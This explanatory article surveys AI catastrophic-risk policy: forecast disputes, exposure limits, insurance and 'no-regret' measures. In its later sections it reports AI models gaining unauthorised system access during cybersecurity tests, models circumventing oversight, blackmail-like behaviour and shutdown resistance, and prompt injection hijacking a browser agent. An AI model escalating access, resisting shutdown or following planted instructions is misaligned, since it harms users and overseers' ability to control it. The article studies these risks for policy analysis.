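# Exposure-based and no-regret approaches to AI catastrophic risk policy

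## The forecasts that AI risk policy usually rests on, and why they are distrusted

Exposure-based and no-regret approaches are ways of making policy on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) without first settling how likely a catastrophe is or when it might happen. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass deaths, the collapse of vital systems or a permanent loss of human control. Much of the worry is about powerful AI, meaning AI able to change society as a whole, for example by matching the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. No such catastrophe has happened and no such AI exists yet, so arguments about what governments should do now rely heavily on forecasts. These forecasts vary widely and change fast, and some critics want to keep the most alarming ones out of public policy.

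### Three kinds of forecast

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A probability of catastrophe, often written P(doom), is an estimate of how likely AI is to cause one, usually by some date. A conditional forecast is an estimate of what follows if a stated event happens, without estimating whether it will. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic win in the next US election would change the chance of a stock market crash. In AI, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center sees a 50% chance of a disastrous end if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

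In practice people mix the three. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano also gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. That timeline forecast is conditional on nobody slowing development down. Such conditions matter to policymakers because a low P(doom) may mean either that the danger is small or that the forecaster expects governments to deal with it in time. In the second case, the low number is no reason for governments to relax.

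### From a probability to a policy

The ordinary argument for acting on a forecast multiplies a probability by a loss. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, that its probability is 2%, and that some measure would remove one hundredth of the risk. The expected benefit of the measure is then

0.02 × 0.01 × $100 trillion = $20 billion,

and a government should adopt it if it costs less than that. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

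Analysts can also run the same calculation in reverse, starting from the cost of a measure and working out how likely the bad event must be for the expected benefit to cover it. This is the break-even probability, and the measure is worth its cost if the event is more likely than that.

break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss)

If the measure costs $10 billion, the break-even probability is $10 billion ÷ (0.01 × $100 trillion), or 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 25% should then both support the measure. If it costs $40 billion, the break-even probability rises to 4%, and only the second person should support it. Disagreement about the probability therefore matters only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. The calculation still requires forecasting, because the share of the risk that a measure would remove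 is itself a conditional forecast, and often a shaky one.

### Timeline forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its dates regularly, so changes in its forecasts are easy to follow. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence.

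Then, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI researchers that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given only even odds that this would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

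The biggest reason Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They calculated from this that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. An honest forecaster should revise on such evidence, but a law takes longer than three months to pass, so one based on the August dates would have been out of date before the vote.

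Others have moved the same way. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). In late November, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% probability that what he calls "Minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a conversation with Kokotajlo published by Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil said most of the gap between their forecasts comes from disagreement over whether AI, without more chips or data, can keep making AI research more efficient through many rounds of improvement. Erdil gives such a runaway a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.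 They agreed that the world needs a workable plan in either case.

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2040 comes from definitions, since automating AI research, reaching "Minimal AGI" and automating all work are different events. But much of it is real disagreement among well-informed people who have seen the same evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that planners should consider a broad range of dates.

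Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a mathematics problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but the score reached 94% in September. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and they did so only slightly.

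### Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk systematically is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-range questions. They made forecasts, debated them, and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

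The Forecasting Research Institute then asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to work together on why they disagreed. The "concerned" participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "sceptical" ones put it at 0.12%.

Later rounds have not closed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports two newer sets of forecasts for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. One comes from a standing panel of experts and the other from four leading AI models, whose median forecast the institute publishes on a dashboard.

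| Forecasters | Event caused by AI | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction | 3% |
| Sceptical group, follow-up study | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, follow-up study | Existential catastrophe | 20% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Global catastrophe | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | Death of at least 10% of humanity | 12.3% |

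The rows do not form a trend, because the later questions cover a wider event than extinction. The estimates are lower for shorter periods. The 2026 expert panel estimated 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, while the AI models' forecasts were 0.47% and 6%. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Individual insiders often give higher estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as estimating a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the risk at more than 10% within a decade. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

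Some of these figures may depend heavily on how the question was asked. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes a survey that the tournament's organisers ran among college graduates. When the question asked for a percentage, the median answer for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the organisers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The respondents were members of the public, so the result does not show that specialists are as easily swayed, but it is a reason for caution about surveys that ask for a percentage and report the median.

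### The case against using these probabilities in policy

Two Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the fullest version of the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments acting on probabilities of human extinction from AI, but not to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts privately.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle of political legitimacy that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability therefore owes the public an explanation of where that probability came from, especially when the policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly for anyone to download. The people and companies who benefit from open models would have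 to give something up because of a speculative risk, and they could fairly ask for the reasoning behind the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to provide that reasoning, and they argue that each one fails.

Some forecasts estimate risk from a reference class, which is a set of similar cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different class might shift that estimate by some 20%, which is tolerable. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it, which are the main unknowns.

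AI risk forecasts lack the kind of theory that lets astronomers estimate the risk from giant asteroids. No human has seen a giant asteroid strike, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can calculate how much energy would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even if they are right, their estimates don't address whether people could control it.

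Forecasters are left with their own judgement, which they might ask others to trust because of past success. But their judgements differ widely. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters' ran from near zero to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no track record could show whose judgement is better on very rare events.

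They support this last claim with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. F is the better forecaster, but their scores differ only on the 1% or so of events whose true probability is below 1%, and the difference there is tiny. If G's floor is ε, the average gap is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, the two common ways of grading forecasts. Chance variation in the scores is much larger than that. To be 95% sure that F comes out ahead, a judge would need about 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, which is a hundred million and a trillion respectively when ε is 0.01.

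These numbers are large partly because F and G answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough. That is still far more than the 38 questions the tournament's organisers could score by mid-2025, so the conclusion holds, though the shortfall is smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that these forecasts tend to be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring rules also encourage overestimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who overstates a remote risk is penalized very little.

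Errors of this kind matter more because some people count extinction as an almost unlimited loss, since it also rules out everyone who might have lived later. In the break-even formula, an unlimited loss drives the break-even probability to zero, so any measure that reduces the risk at all is justified, whatever its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. Even with a finite loss of billions of lives, a 1% risk could still seem to justify halting AI development.

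They propose that governments choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do good on balance "even if the risk is negligible", an idea they have since developed into a case for resilience. They still see a use for forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores or effects on jobs, which come true or fail soon enough to test the forecaster. Even then, they advise checking how the question defines its terms. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate examinations.

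### Replies to the critics

Defenders of forecasting answer that someone who calls a risk "negligible" has also made a forecast, but in a word that people interpret differently. Numbers make the disagreement visible and let others see when it shifts. Suppose one person puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 10%. Both say that a crippling cyberattack by an AI system would alarm them, but the first would move to 1% and the second would hardly move. Their answers show that the second person already expected such attacks and the first did not, so they disagree about something they can check within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its follow-up study to find questions like this that would resolve by 2030 and change the participants' minds the most.

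This is a good argument for asking forecasters for numbers, but a weaker one for letting a government restrict people based on those numbers, which the original complaint disputed. Harford raises a separate doubt, that even an accurate number can fail to inform the decision. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles.

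Newer evidence also weakens one of the critics' arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who gives these estimates weight should prefer the superforecasters', since trained forecasters had outperformed subject experts in earlier research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the scores that AI systems later reached on three benchmarks. The experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. These results remove a reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction to the experts' 3%, though they don't show that 3% is correct.

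AI forecasters do not yet solve this problem either. A model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, but as with human forecasters, a good record on questions that resolve quickly may not carry over to rare and distant events. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, which policy needs most, among the things AI has yet to prove it can do.

The most damaging objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that it also undermines their own claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. That claim also concerns an unprecedented event, with no reference class or tested theory behind it. If nobody can know that the risk is high, then nobody can know that it is low or that restrictions would increase it. Their test for good policy is also one-sided, because they ask whether a measure helps if the risk is negligible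 but say little about whether it is enough if the risk is large.

Skeptics of these forecasts answer that people who want to take freedoms away must justify their numbers, while people who would leave things alone need not. This has real force as a principle of liberal government, but it is a moral default and gives no information about the size of the danger. It also assumes that leaving things alone imposes nothing on anyone, which a person who fears being killed by someone else's AI system would dispute. The exchange still supports the modest advice to look for measures whose merits depend as little as possible on the disputed numbers.

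Several families of proposals try to follow it:

- Exposure limits cap how much a single failure or attack could destroy, whatever its probability.
- No-regret measures leave society better off than inaction in every scenario considered.
- If-then commitments require stated safeguards once an AI model has a stated capability, and delay if the safeguards are not ready.
- Capacity-building gives governments the staff, information and powers to act later, when they know more.
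- Resilience investments help society to withstand harm, adapt and recover, and many of them pay off even if no AI catastrophe ever comes.
- Portfolio approaches spread safety effort over several scenarios or methods, and the barbell version puts most resources into very safe choices and a few into high-risk, high-gain ones.

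## Limiting exposure instead of predicting the event

An exposure limit can be simple. A company might let one AI model run no more than 50 of its factories, for example, or give an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) an account with only $500 in it. Neither rule requires anyone to estimate how often the model or agent will go wrong.

Exposure is how much a given failure or attack would destroy if it happened. People often confuse it with how likely the failure or attack is.

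### An event and its effect

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, built much of his work on this distinction. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, illustrates it with a trader who tells the boss that the market will probably go up. The boss then finds that the trader has bet on a fall, and is furious. But the trader is being consistent. Suppose the market has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%. It will probably rise, but its average change is 0.7 × 1% − 0.3 × 10% = −2.3%, so the bet on a fall makes money on average. (These figures are illustrative.)

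Disaster planners make a similar separation. They treat risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as in PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015). The hazard is the harmful process, such as a flood. Exposure, in UNDRR's *The Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017), the glossary of the UN's disaster-risk office, means the people, housing and other assets in the places that the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is how easily it harms them. In the simplest version,

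expected loss = probability of the hazard × value within its reach × share of that value destroyed.

Of the UN's three risk terms (hazard, exposure and vulnerability), "exposure" is only the second. Taleb's use of the word is closer to the product of the last two, and we use it in that wider sense here. For an AI system, the hazard might be a malfunction or an attacker who hijacks the model, and the value within reach is whatever the model controls or can access. An exposure limit reduces the last two terms without changing the probability of the hazard.

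### Why Taleb distrusts forecasts of catastrophes

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that a single forecast number is useless for fat-tailed quantities, even if it turns out to be right. In these quantities, a few extreme cases account for most of the total, so the average of a sample approaches the true average extremely slowly. If a fifth of the cases hold four-fifths of the total, it takes about 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations would under a bell curve. Their main example is pandemic deaths, where they find tails so fat that the theoretical average appears to be infinite.

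Advocates of limiting exposure advise planners to study extreme events and prepare for those. Dutch engineers, for example, build dykes for extreme sea levels, including some higher than any on record. But the engineers still need a statistical model of the extremes to decide how high to build, so this approach doesn't avoid forecasting altogether.

The statistics do not transfer directly to AI, because Taleb and his co-authors had data from 72 pandemics and there have been no AI catastrophes to draw on. Their point about harm that multiplies transfers better. Suppose experts expect a computer worm to double its reach ten times before someone stops it, growing from one infected machine to 1,024. If five and fifteen doublings are equally likely instead, the average number of doublings is still ten, but the average number of infected machines is (32 + 32,768) ÷ 2 = 16,400. Uncertainty about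 growth raises the expected harm about sixteenfold, which is a reason for more caution. This applies to malicious code or an AI system that copies itself, but not to a model that misreads X-rays. Taleb and his co-authors also reserve their precautionary advice for systemic risks that multiply.

### Testing the argument's premises

The case for exposure limits in AI policy rests on three premises:

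- Losses are easier to know than probabilities.
- People can cap losses.
- A cap works whatever the probability.

Losses are certainly easier to know when they come from an inventory. A hospital knows how many beds it has, but nobody knows how often a new AI model will fail there. For catastrophes, though, Taleb's own mathematics points the other way. If losses have a fat tail with exponent α (lower means fatter), the average loss among all events larger than some high threshold K is

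K × α ÷ (α − 1).

If the threshold K is $1 billion, the average loss above it is $2 billion when the tail exponent α is 2, but $7.7 billion when α is 1.15. Two analysts could therefore agree on the chance of a loss above $1 billion and still differ almost fourfold on its expected size. Taleb accepts that yes-or-no forecasts are less prone to this kind of error than estimates of losses. Planners can often know the maximum possible loss, which is the value of everything the event could reach, and they need only that figure to set exposure limits.

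The probability of an AI catastrophe may also be easier to estimate than the exposure-based approach assumes. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024), a law professor's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, breaks extinction by AI into three steps: someone builds an extremely capable AI, it does not share human goals, and it displaces humanity. Each step has partial precedents, such as species that humans have driven extinct, and multiplying the estimates for the steps gives a probability of extinction. But the errors multiply too, so if each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 3, the product could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction. An estimate that rough is better than none, but it would not settle many of the disputes about policy.

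People can cap losses where an engineer or a contract can keep failures separate. The cap fails if supposedly separate systems share a hidden weakness, or if the AI system can get around it.

A cap limits the loss from a failure however likely the failure is, but whether the cap is worth imposing still depends on that probability.

### A thousand facilities

Suppose one AI model runs 1,000 facilities. If it fails, it fails everywhere at once, and each facility loses 1 unit. Expert estimates of the annual probability of such a failure range from 0.1% to 10%. A regulator considers limiting any one model to 50 facilities, which would cap the loss at 50 units and cost 2 units a year. Assume for now that the other 950 facilities go back to older software that cannot fail in this way.

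The limit removes 95% of a 1,000-unit loss, so the break-even probability is 2 ÷ (0.95 × 1,000), or about 0.21%.

| Annual probability of failure | Expected annual loss without the limit | Expected annual loss with the limit, plus its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.05 |
| 0.21% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 7 |

The break-even probability of 0.21% lies inside the disputed range, so the regulator cannot ignore the dispute. Someone who is sure that the probability is 0.1% should oppose the limit. But although the experts disagree by a factor of 100, the regulator needs to know only whether the true probability is above 0.21%, which is a much easier question than what it is exactly. If the limit cost less than 0.95 units a year, it would be worth adopting at every probability in the range, and the regulator would not need to resolve the dispute.

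For such cases, Tokson instead favours maximin, which selects the policy with the best worst-case outcome. The largest loss in a year is 52 units with the limit and 1,000 without it, so maximin selects the limit. It would do so even if the probability of failure were one in a billion, which is hard to defend. Tokson avoids this by reserving maximin for "nontrivial" risks of catastrophe, but deciding which risks are nontrivial requires at least a rough forecast.

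The calculation changes if the other 950 facilities switch to 19 rival AI models instead of older software. Suppose each of the 20 models has the same annual probability *p* of failing, independently of the others. The expected loss is then 20 × *p* × 50, or 1,000*p*, the same as with a single model, but a loss of 1,000 in one year is much less likely. If *p* is 10%, a single model causes a loss of that size about once a decade. With 20 models, at least one fails in 88% of years, but all 20 almost never fail together.

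That protection is worth paying for if big failures are disproportionately bad. Patients can go elsewhere when 50 hospitals close, but they may have nowhere to go when 1,000 do. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the number of failures, so that 1,000 failures still cause a loss of 1,000 units but 50 cause a loss of only 2.5. Twenty independent models then cut the expected loss from 1,000*p* to about 50*p*, and the break-even probability is again about 0.21%. This assumes that the models fail independently. If they share a flaw, it could cause more than 50 failures at once.

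### Limits on release, access and dependence

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users and lets in more as evidence accumulates, so that an undiscovered flaw cannot hurt everyone at once. Anthropic says in its IPO prospectus of October 2026 that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if its evaluations or monitoring show a need for more testing, and warns investors that doing so could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A staged release catches only the flaws that appear at small scale. A model that works well in 50 power plants might still behave badly when it runs every plant and they interact.

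Developers also limit what agents can access. When Anthropic launched its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025, it started with 1,000 subscribers, blocked the agent from financial sites, and made it ask before buying anything or sharing personal data. In Anthropic's tests, attackers who hid instructions in web pages and emails still hijacked the agent 11.2% of the time despite its defences. An agent that cannot open a bank's website can do little financial damage even when hijacked, so the block would remain useful even if the success rate fell to 1%.

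Exposure limits work only as well as they are enforced. Mills reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials and changed system settings. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. But the testers had evidently misjudged what the models could reach, and an exposure limit depends on judging that correctly.

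Avoiding dependence on one model is the real-world version of the 50-facility rule, and it is harder than it looks because many AI products are built on a few "foundation models", general-purpose systems that other companies adapt. A hospital group that buys its scheduling, billing and diagnostic tools from three suppliers may be relying on the same foundation model for all three. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identifies this concentration as the one genuinely new problem for insurers, because a single upstream failure could produce claims from many customers at once.

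### Insurance and liability

Insurers have been limiting their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the US industry, issued forms effective from January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The forms define generative AI broadly, as any system trained on data that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. A lawyer interviewed in July by the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026) expected insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly but said nobody yet knew how broad they would be.

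An insurer can eliminate its exposure to certain events by excluding them from coverage. It then pays nothing for those events, however common they are, and no longer needs to forecast them. The exclusion doesn't reduce the damage, which the uninsured customer or the victim now bears.

Ordinary insurance also moves losses without removing them, and it relies on pooling many separate risks. If an insurer covers 1,000 facilities that each have a 1% chance of a loss each year, and the failures are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year and will usually get between 4 and 16. If all 1,000 run on one model with a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer can expect 1,000 claims in about one year out of 100 and none in the others. Leung and colleagues list independent losses and a bounded maximum loss among the conditions that make a risk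 insurable, and a shared model can violate both. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. Its insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, and that settlement was far smaller than a catastrophic loss.

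*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes ways to raise more money for victims of an AI catastrophe. AI companies could own a mutual insurer that covers them all against catastrophe, or insurers could sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if the disaster happens. If damages bankrupted the company responsible, the rest of the industry could pay what remained. These schemes would compensate more victims, but only by spreading the loss after it has happened.

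Liability and insurance can reduce harm only by changing what companies do beforehand. Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful, but the incentive stops growing once the damages exceed everything the company owns. A company worth $50 billion has no more to lose from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $50 billion one. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers could supply some of the missing incentive by inspecting AI companies, charging the riskier ones more and refusing to cover the riskiest. But insurance also makes its customers less careful, so it could increase or reduce harm overall. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the benefits are unlikely to appear without a law requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised mutual insurer.

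Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants a stronger AI insurance market because it would speed up adoption. But faster adoption would make society depend on AI in more places, so total exposure could rise even if each policy had a strict cap.

### A hospital, a power grid and everyone

If an AI model in one hospital starts recommending the wrong drug doses, the hospital can count the patients at risk, require a pharmacist to approve unusual doses, and go back to manual prescribing. Other hospitals can take some of its patients. An insurer can cover the hospital along with many others that use different systems. Exposure limits work very well here, but so do forecasts, because such errors happen often enough to measure their frequency.

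Limiting exposure is harder in a power grid. Suppose many utilities use one model to balance supply and demand, and a faulty update makes it fail everywhere at once. Limiting each model to 50 utilities would help, but the grid can spread the failure to utilities that have never used the model. In August 2003, a few power lines failed in Ohio while a software bug disabled the control-room alarms, and about 50 million people lost power. An effective cap on losses therefore has to include physical measures, such as ways to split the grid into sections and run them by hand. Losses also grow the longer an outage lasts, as water pumps stop and hospital generators run out of fuel. Engineers can still limit the damage to one region, and other regions can send help.

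Loss of control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. If the system is powerful enough for this to threaten humanity as a whole, everything of value is exposed, and there is no unaffected region to send help. Limiting the number of facilities it runs does little good, because one such system may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A hospital can avoid the risk of a dosing model by refusing to buy it, but nobody can opt out of this risk. A person who has never used AI, in a country that has banned it, is as exposed as anyone else.

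Unlike a flood, a capable AI that resists control might look for ways around the cap. Mills reports Anthropic's warnings that models are getting better at circumventing oversight, and that some, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and attempts to resist shutdown. Isolated computers, spending limits and restricted access are still worth having, since they may contain a system that cannot yet defeat them. But knowing how long they will work requires forecasting AI capabilities, which exposure limits were supposed to make unnecessary.

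Insurance cannot cover a disaster that leaves nobody to pay or to claim. Averages are also a poor guide, because the loss can happen only once. With an annual probability of 0.1%, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. At 1% it is 37%, and at 10% it is 0.003%. Taleb and his co-authors compare using ordinary cost-benefit analysis for such risks to using it for Russian roulette, where a player who wins five rounds and loses the sixth cannot offset the loss with the earlier wins.

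The remaining option is to make the event less likely, for example through safety tests before release or restrictions on who may obtain powerful AI. For risks of ruin, Taleb and colleagues would require those who create the danger to provide "evidence of no harm" before going ahead. They acknowledge that some claims of risk are frivolous and that only a few risks warrant this requirement. Whether loss of control is one of them depends on whether it is a realistic possibility, and setting a cap does not help determine that.

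## What makes a measure "no regret"

Some measures seem worth paying for however likely a catastrophe is. Repairing leaking pipes helps a water company prepare for a drought, and it saves water even if the drought never comes. Climate planners call such measures "no-regret". People who work on AI policy have borrowed the term, but they use it for at least four different standards, and a measure can meet one and fail another.

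### A phrase from climate policy

In January 1989, US Secretary of State James Baker told a new international climate panel that governments could probably not afford to wait for scientists to resolve all the uncertainties. But he said their first steps should make sense on their own merits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel*. Saving energy, for example, would also make a country less dependent on foreign oil.

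"No regrets" then became one of three principles that American negotiators took into the talks on the 1992 UN climate convention. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995), a history by the US environmental officials Hecht and Tirpak, describes it as a preference for policies "useful in their own right". The principle appealed to the government because the science was uncertain.

Later definitions set different conditions. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, part of the UN climate panel's 2001 assessment, applies the term to emissions cuts whose benefits exceed their costs, not counting the climate damage they prevent. In UKCIP's *Identifying Adaptation Options* (2007), a British guide to preparing for a changing climate, a no-regrets measure must be worthwhile however much the climate changes. *Adaptation in the UK* (Ranger, Millner and colleagues, 2010) adds that the measure must not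 limit people's flexibility later. It warns in a footnote that such a measure may still cause regret about its cost or about other investments it displaced. ClimateXChange's *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions*, a Scottish brief, excludes anything that involves hard trade-offs with other policy goals.

These differences affect decisions. Ranger and colleagues count keeping new buildings off flood-prone land as no-regrets but note that it may conflict with targets for new housing, and such a conflict would disqualify it under the Scottish definition. UKCIP lists "avoiding building in high-risk areas" as no-regrets but restricting development in flood-prone areas as "low-regrets".

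### Four standards applied to one choice

Suppose powerful AI will come either soon, while society is unprepared, or late. A government can wait, adopt a modest package (such as more testing of AI models and more technical experts in government), or adopt the package and add heavy measures such as compulsory tests and extreme security at AI companies. The payoffs are illustrative and include the cost of each policy.

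| Policy | Payoff if AI comes soon | Payoff if AI comes late | Worst payoff | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −100 | 0 | −100 | 70 |
| Modest package | −80 | +5 | −80 | 50 |
| Modest package plus heavy measures | −30 | −20 | −30 | 25 |

The modest package is better than inaction in every scenario. It loses 80 instead of 100 if AI comes soon, and gains 5 instead of nothing if AI comes late. This is the usual meaning of "no regret", and a government can apply it without a forecast. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a businessman who would buy a property whether the Democrats or the Republicans won the next election, and so can go ahead without predicting the winner. Savage thought few decisions are this easy.

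Other people use "no regret" to mean only that a measure costs little if it turns out to be a mistake, which UKCIP calls "low-regrets". Suppose a government trains engineers to run the power grid by hand, which costs 2 units if AI comes late and saves 30 if it comes soon. The training is worse than inaction if AI comes late, so it isn't strictly no-regret, but it is worth its cost if the probability that AI comes soon is above 2 ÷ (2 + 30), or about 6%. Many people who disagree about AI would accept that the probability is that high, but the case for the training still depends on this forecast.

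In 1951, Savage also proposed a rule that uses "regret" in a technical sense. The regret of a policy in a given scenario is the difference between its payoff and the payoff of the best policy for that scenario. If AI comes soon, the best possible payoff is −30, so the modest package has a regret of 50. If AI comes late, the best is +5, so the heavy measures have a regret of 25. Under Savage's rule, minimax regret, the government chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which here is the heavy measures. The modest package, which most people would call "no-regret", has twice the worst-case regret of the heavy measures.

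Climate researchers still use this rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertain numbers within each economic model of the climate but assigns no probabilities to the models themselves. It then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall, measured against the best policy under each model.

Maximin, the rule that Tokson favours, compares policies only by their worst payoffs. Like minimax regret, it selects the heavy measures in the table, but the two rules can disagree. If the heavy measures lost 60 instead of 20 when AI came late, maximin would still select them, because −60 is better than −80. But their worst regret would rise to 65, so minimax regret would select the modest package instead.

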